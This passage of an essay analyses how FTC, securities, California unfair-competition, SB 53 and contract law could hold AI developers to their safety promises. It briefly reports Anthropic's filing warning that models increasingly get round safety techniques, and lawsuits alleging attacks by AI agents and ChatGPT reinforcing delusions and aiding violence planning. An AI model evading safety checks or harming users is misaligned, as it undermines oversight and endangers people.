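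Many of the precedents are about privacy. In 2023 the FTC alleged that BetterHelp, an online counselling service, had shared users' health information with advertising platforms after promising to keep it private. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million and to stop sharing such data for advertising. It did not admit wrongdoing, and the case ended without a finding on the allegation.

The FTC has also pursued companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary schemes, such as the former Privacy Shield for Europeans' data. In *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*, the law firm Kelley Drye cited those cases to argue that the FTC could enforce the White House pledge of July 2023. Executives had affirmed the pledge in public, and several companies repeated it on their websites. Loose wording might not protect them, because the FTC considers the "net impression" a statement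 leaves on an ordinary consumer. However, the FTC appears to have brought no case over the pledge.

The main obstacle is showing that the promise was material to customers. People who use a counselling service obviously care who sees their records. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan holidays may not care whether its developer has an external auditor, although a hospital buying the same model might. The FTC also generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, and a 2021 Supreme Court ruling made it harder for the agency to win refunds.

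### The FTC's demands of 2026

The FTC began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026 and subpoenaed both in October, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). In *Scoop*, Curi (2026) cites a person familiar with the investigation who said each subpoena was more than 50 pages long and requested documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Curi reported that people at other AI companies received similar demands.

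The FTC can issue a subpoena without accusing a company of breaking the law. The reports mention only the agency's general power over unfair or deceptive conduct, and they identify no statement that it considers false. The request for marketing materials would fit a deception case, in which officials compare what a company told customers with what it did. The incident records would also fit an unfairness case, which doesn't require a broken promise. The FTC would instead have to show that the conduct caused substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that its benefits did not outweigh.

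Whichever legal theory it uses, the FTC can obtain internal records that researchers who score companies' commitments have never seen. That power alone gives a company a reason to check whether its public claims are true.

In July 2026, the FTC proposed interpreting AI companies' promises broadly. The policy would treat years of marketing as an implied claim that AI products give the best answer they can, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC seeks comment on AI accuracy policy statement* (2026). Secretly steering a model away from that answer could then count as deception, even if the company did it to obey a state law.

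The proposal could complicate some safety and ethics commitments. For example, a company that keeps a promise to reduce bias by adjusting its model's answers might be accused of breaking another promise. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) warns of uncertainty for companies with their own responsible-AI commitments, at least until a court tests the theory. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) suggests that a company may be able to avoid the problem by truthfully explaining what its model is meant to do.

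### Misleading investors

On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company needs before it first sells shares to the public. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue, without proving intent, if such a document contained a material falsehood or a misleading omission when it took effect. For statements made elsewhere, such as in a blog post, investors usually have to prove that the company was at least reckless and that the falsehood cost them money.

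A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important, and courts often dismiss suits over general expressions of optimism, which lawyers call puffery. The cover pages of Anthropic's filing contain statements that a court would probably treat differently:

- The company's "commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility" is probably too general to support a lawsuit.
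- The filing also describes a trust of financially disinterested trustees, who will generally be able to elect a majority of the board. Anyone can check that claim against the company's charter.
- The same trust "is intended to operate as an independent body". To attack that statement, an investor would need evidence of what the company intended.

Nobody has shown that any of these statements is false.

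According to *Anthropic's risk factors include the end of humanity* (Nolan, 2026), the filing also warns that Anthropic's models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline". Such warnings help protect the company, because investors can hardly complain about a danger it described to them. But a warning that something may happen can be misleading if it has already happened. The website The State of AI describes a dilemma for the company: a candid warning gives opponents a written admission of danger, while an understated one may contradict what its researchers have said publicly.

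The closest precedent comes from coal mining. Massey Energy had told investors about its good safety record before an explosion at one of its mines killed 29 people in 2010. Investors sued, alleging that the company had misrepresented that record, and a judge let the case proceed in 2012. The parties settled for $265 million. That sum is encouraging for anyone who wants safety claims to have consequences, but investors could sue only after a disaster and a fall in the share price.

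### California's unfair-competition law

California's Unfair Competition Law bans business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A practice can count as fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public. In 2002 the state's Supreme Court let an activist's suit proceed against Nike over its public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories. Nike settled the next year, before any court had decided whether the statements were false.

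That activist could not bring the case today. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property, which is the main obstacle for members of the public. An organisation that has spent its own resources responding to a company's conduct may still meet this requirement.

On 12 November 2026, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits used this law to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). The practices they call unlawful include developing superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves. A day after the filing, no court had ruled and no defendant had responded, according to *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic,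 Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the danger of the technology rather than broken pledges. Its introduction alleges a series of attacks by AI agents and quotes executives' warnings, including Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly". To win on that basis, the nonprofit plaintiffs would have to persuade a court that building these models is itself unlawful or unfair, which is much harder than showing that a company misdescribed its tests.

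State attorneys general have made a more conventional argument. Eight of them sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and helps users plan violence, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Iowa's attorney general accused the company of claiming the product was safe. OpenAI replied that it had built industry-leading protections for young users and that no system can be perfect.

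Arkansas is seeking $10,000 per violation and a pause in testing advanced models, according to *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026). Arkansas's allegations are also unproven, but companies have reason to take such suits seriously. Meta had already agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026).

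### SB 53's rule on misleading statements

SB 53 forbids a large frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its own safety framework, about the catastrophic risks of its models, or about how it manages those risks. The attorney general does not have to show that a customer relied on the statement or lost money.

The rule excuses a statement the company made in good faith if it was reasonable in the circumstances. No court appears to have ruled on it yet, so the FTC's privacy cases are the nearest guide. A developer that said it had run two outside tests when it had run only one would have a poor defence, but a developer whose tester had misreported the work might have a good one.

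### Promises in government contracts

A government agency can make a voluntary promise binding by writing it into a contract. If the company then breaks the promise, the agency can demand performance or end the contract. The company may also violate the False Claims Act if it knowingly misleads the government about something that matters to the government's decision to pay. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep up to 30 percent of the money recovered.

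Aerojet Rocketdyne, a rocket engine maker, paid $9 million in 2022 to settle a whistleblower's allegation that it had misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity rules in federal contracts. Like the BetterHelp, Massey and Nike cases, this one ended without a finding that the company had misled anyone. These cases are therefore evidence that such suits can be expensive, but weaker evidence that courts will punish broken promises.

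The main obstacle is that the promise must matter to the contract. An agency that buys a chatbot without mentioning the accord would struggle to argue that it paid for an external audit.

The government can also use its purchasing power against a company that keeps its own limits. According to Nolan, President Trump said in February 2026 that he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to allow some lawful uses, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Department of War designated it a supply-chain risk. A district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated unlawfully, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Whatever the outcome, other suppliers have learned that they can lose a customer by keeping a commitment.

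### If a company fails to hire its auditor

Suppose a developer promises on its website to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, as the accord's signatories have agreed to do. On 1 January 2027 it still has not hired one. It sells subscriptions to the public, shares to investors and software to a federal agency.

The missed deadline does not by itself prove deception, because the company may have meant to keep its promise. The FTC would have a weak case if the chosen auditor withdrew on 30 December and the company announced this the next day. Its case would be much stronger if executives had agreed in early December not to hire an auditor, and strongest if the company went on to advertise its models as "independently audited", which would be a false claim about the present. The FTC would still have to show that the claim mattered to consumers.

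The other routes depend on further facts:

- **Investors** could sue if the company had repeated the promise to them and the share price fell when they learned the truth. If the price did not move, they would have little to claim.
- **A subscriber in California** would have to show that the promise led to a purchase or a higher payment. The attorney general would not need to prove such a loss.
- **SB 53** would apply if the company had falsely said that it followed a framework requiring the auditor, or had misled the public about how it manages catastrophic risks.
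- **The federal agency** could act if its contract required an auditor, or if the company had falsely certified that it had one to get paid.

The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the task force that agreed the deadlines, and he attended its meeting with the companies, according to Stan. He knows what the companies promised, but a case against one of them would draw attention to the failure of a deal he helped arrange.

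The accord's signatories only "aim to" convene their board committees by 31 January, so if a company misses that date, a plaintiff has to prove that it never really tried to hold the meeting. A draft agenda and a few emails about dates could be enough to defeat the claim. A broken promise to hire an auditor is easier to prove, because the plaintiff can show that nobody was hired. However, a company that signs a contract on 31 December for work starting in the summer has still kept that promise.

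### Does liability make promises vaguer?

A lawyer who compares those two promises will probably advise a client to write "aim to" wherever possible. In its online account of its safety practices, Anthropic says it is "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments. That phrase does not specify which ones it has met. It may be accurate, but it would be hard to challenge in court.

The earlier example of a company that fakes compliance helps show when a company benefits from vagueness. That company gained 2 by carrying out its framework and 11 by ignoring it, so liability has to reduce a faker's gain by more than 9 on average for compliance to be the better choice.

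But the company can also publish a framework too vague to break, at a cost of 1. If this earns it a reputation worth 4, it gains 3, which is more than it would gain by keeping a specific promise. If customers notice the vagueness and the reputation is worth only 2, the company gains 1, and keeping a specific promise is the best choice. Liability therefore works better when somebody helps customers tell specific promises from vague ones, as Stelling and colleagues did when they graded the frameworks.

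Those who favour liability reply that false assurance does harm too. A hospital may test a model less because its developer claims that outsiders have tested it. Legislators may put off a law because they believe auditors are already at work. A company that pays for a real audit may lose customers to a rival that falsely claims to have had one. If a company replaces a specific promise it never meant to keep with a vague one, the public loses only false assurance.

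This reply works for dishonest promises. The main drawback of liability is that it discourages cautious companies from making honest promises they might fail to keep. A good-faith exception, such as the one in SB 53, reduces this effect.

It does less to protect candour about danger. The nonprofits' complaint quotes executives' warnings as evidence against their companies, and if courts give those warnings much weight, executives will have good reason to say less about the risks they see.
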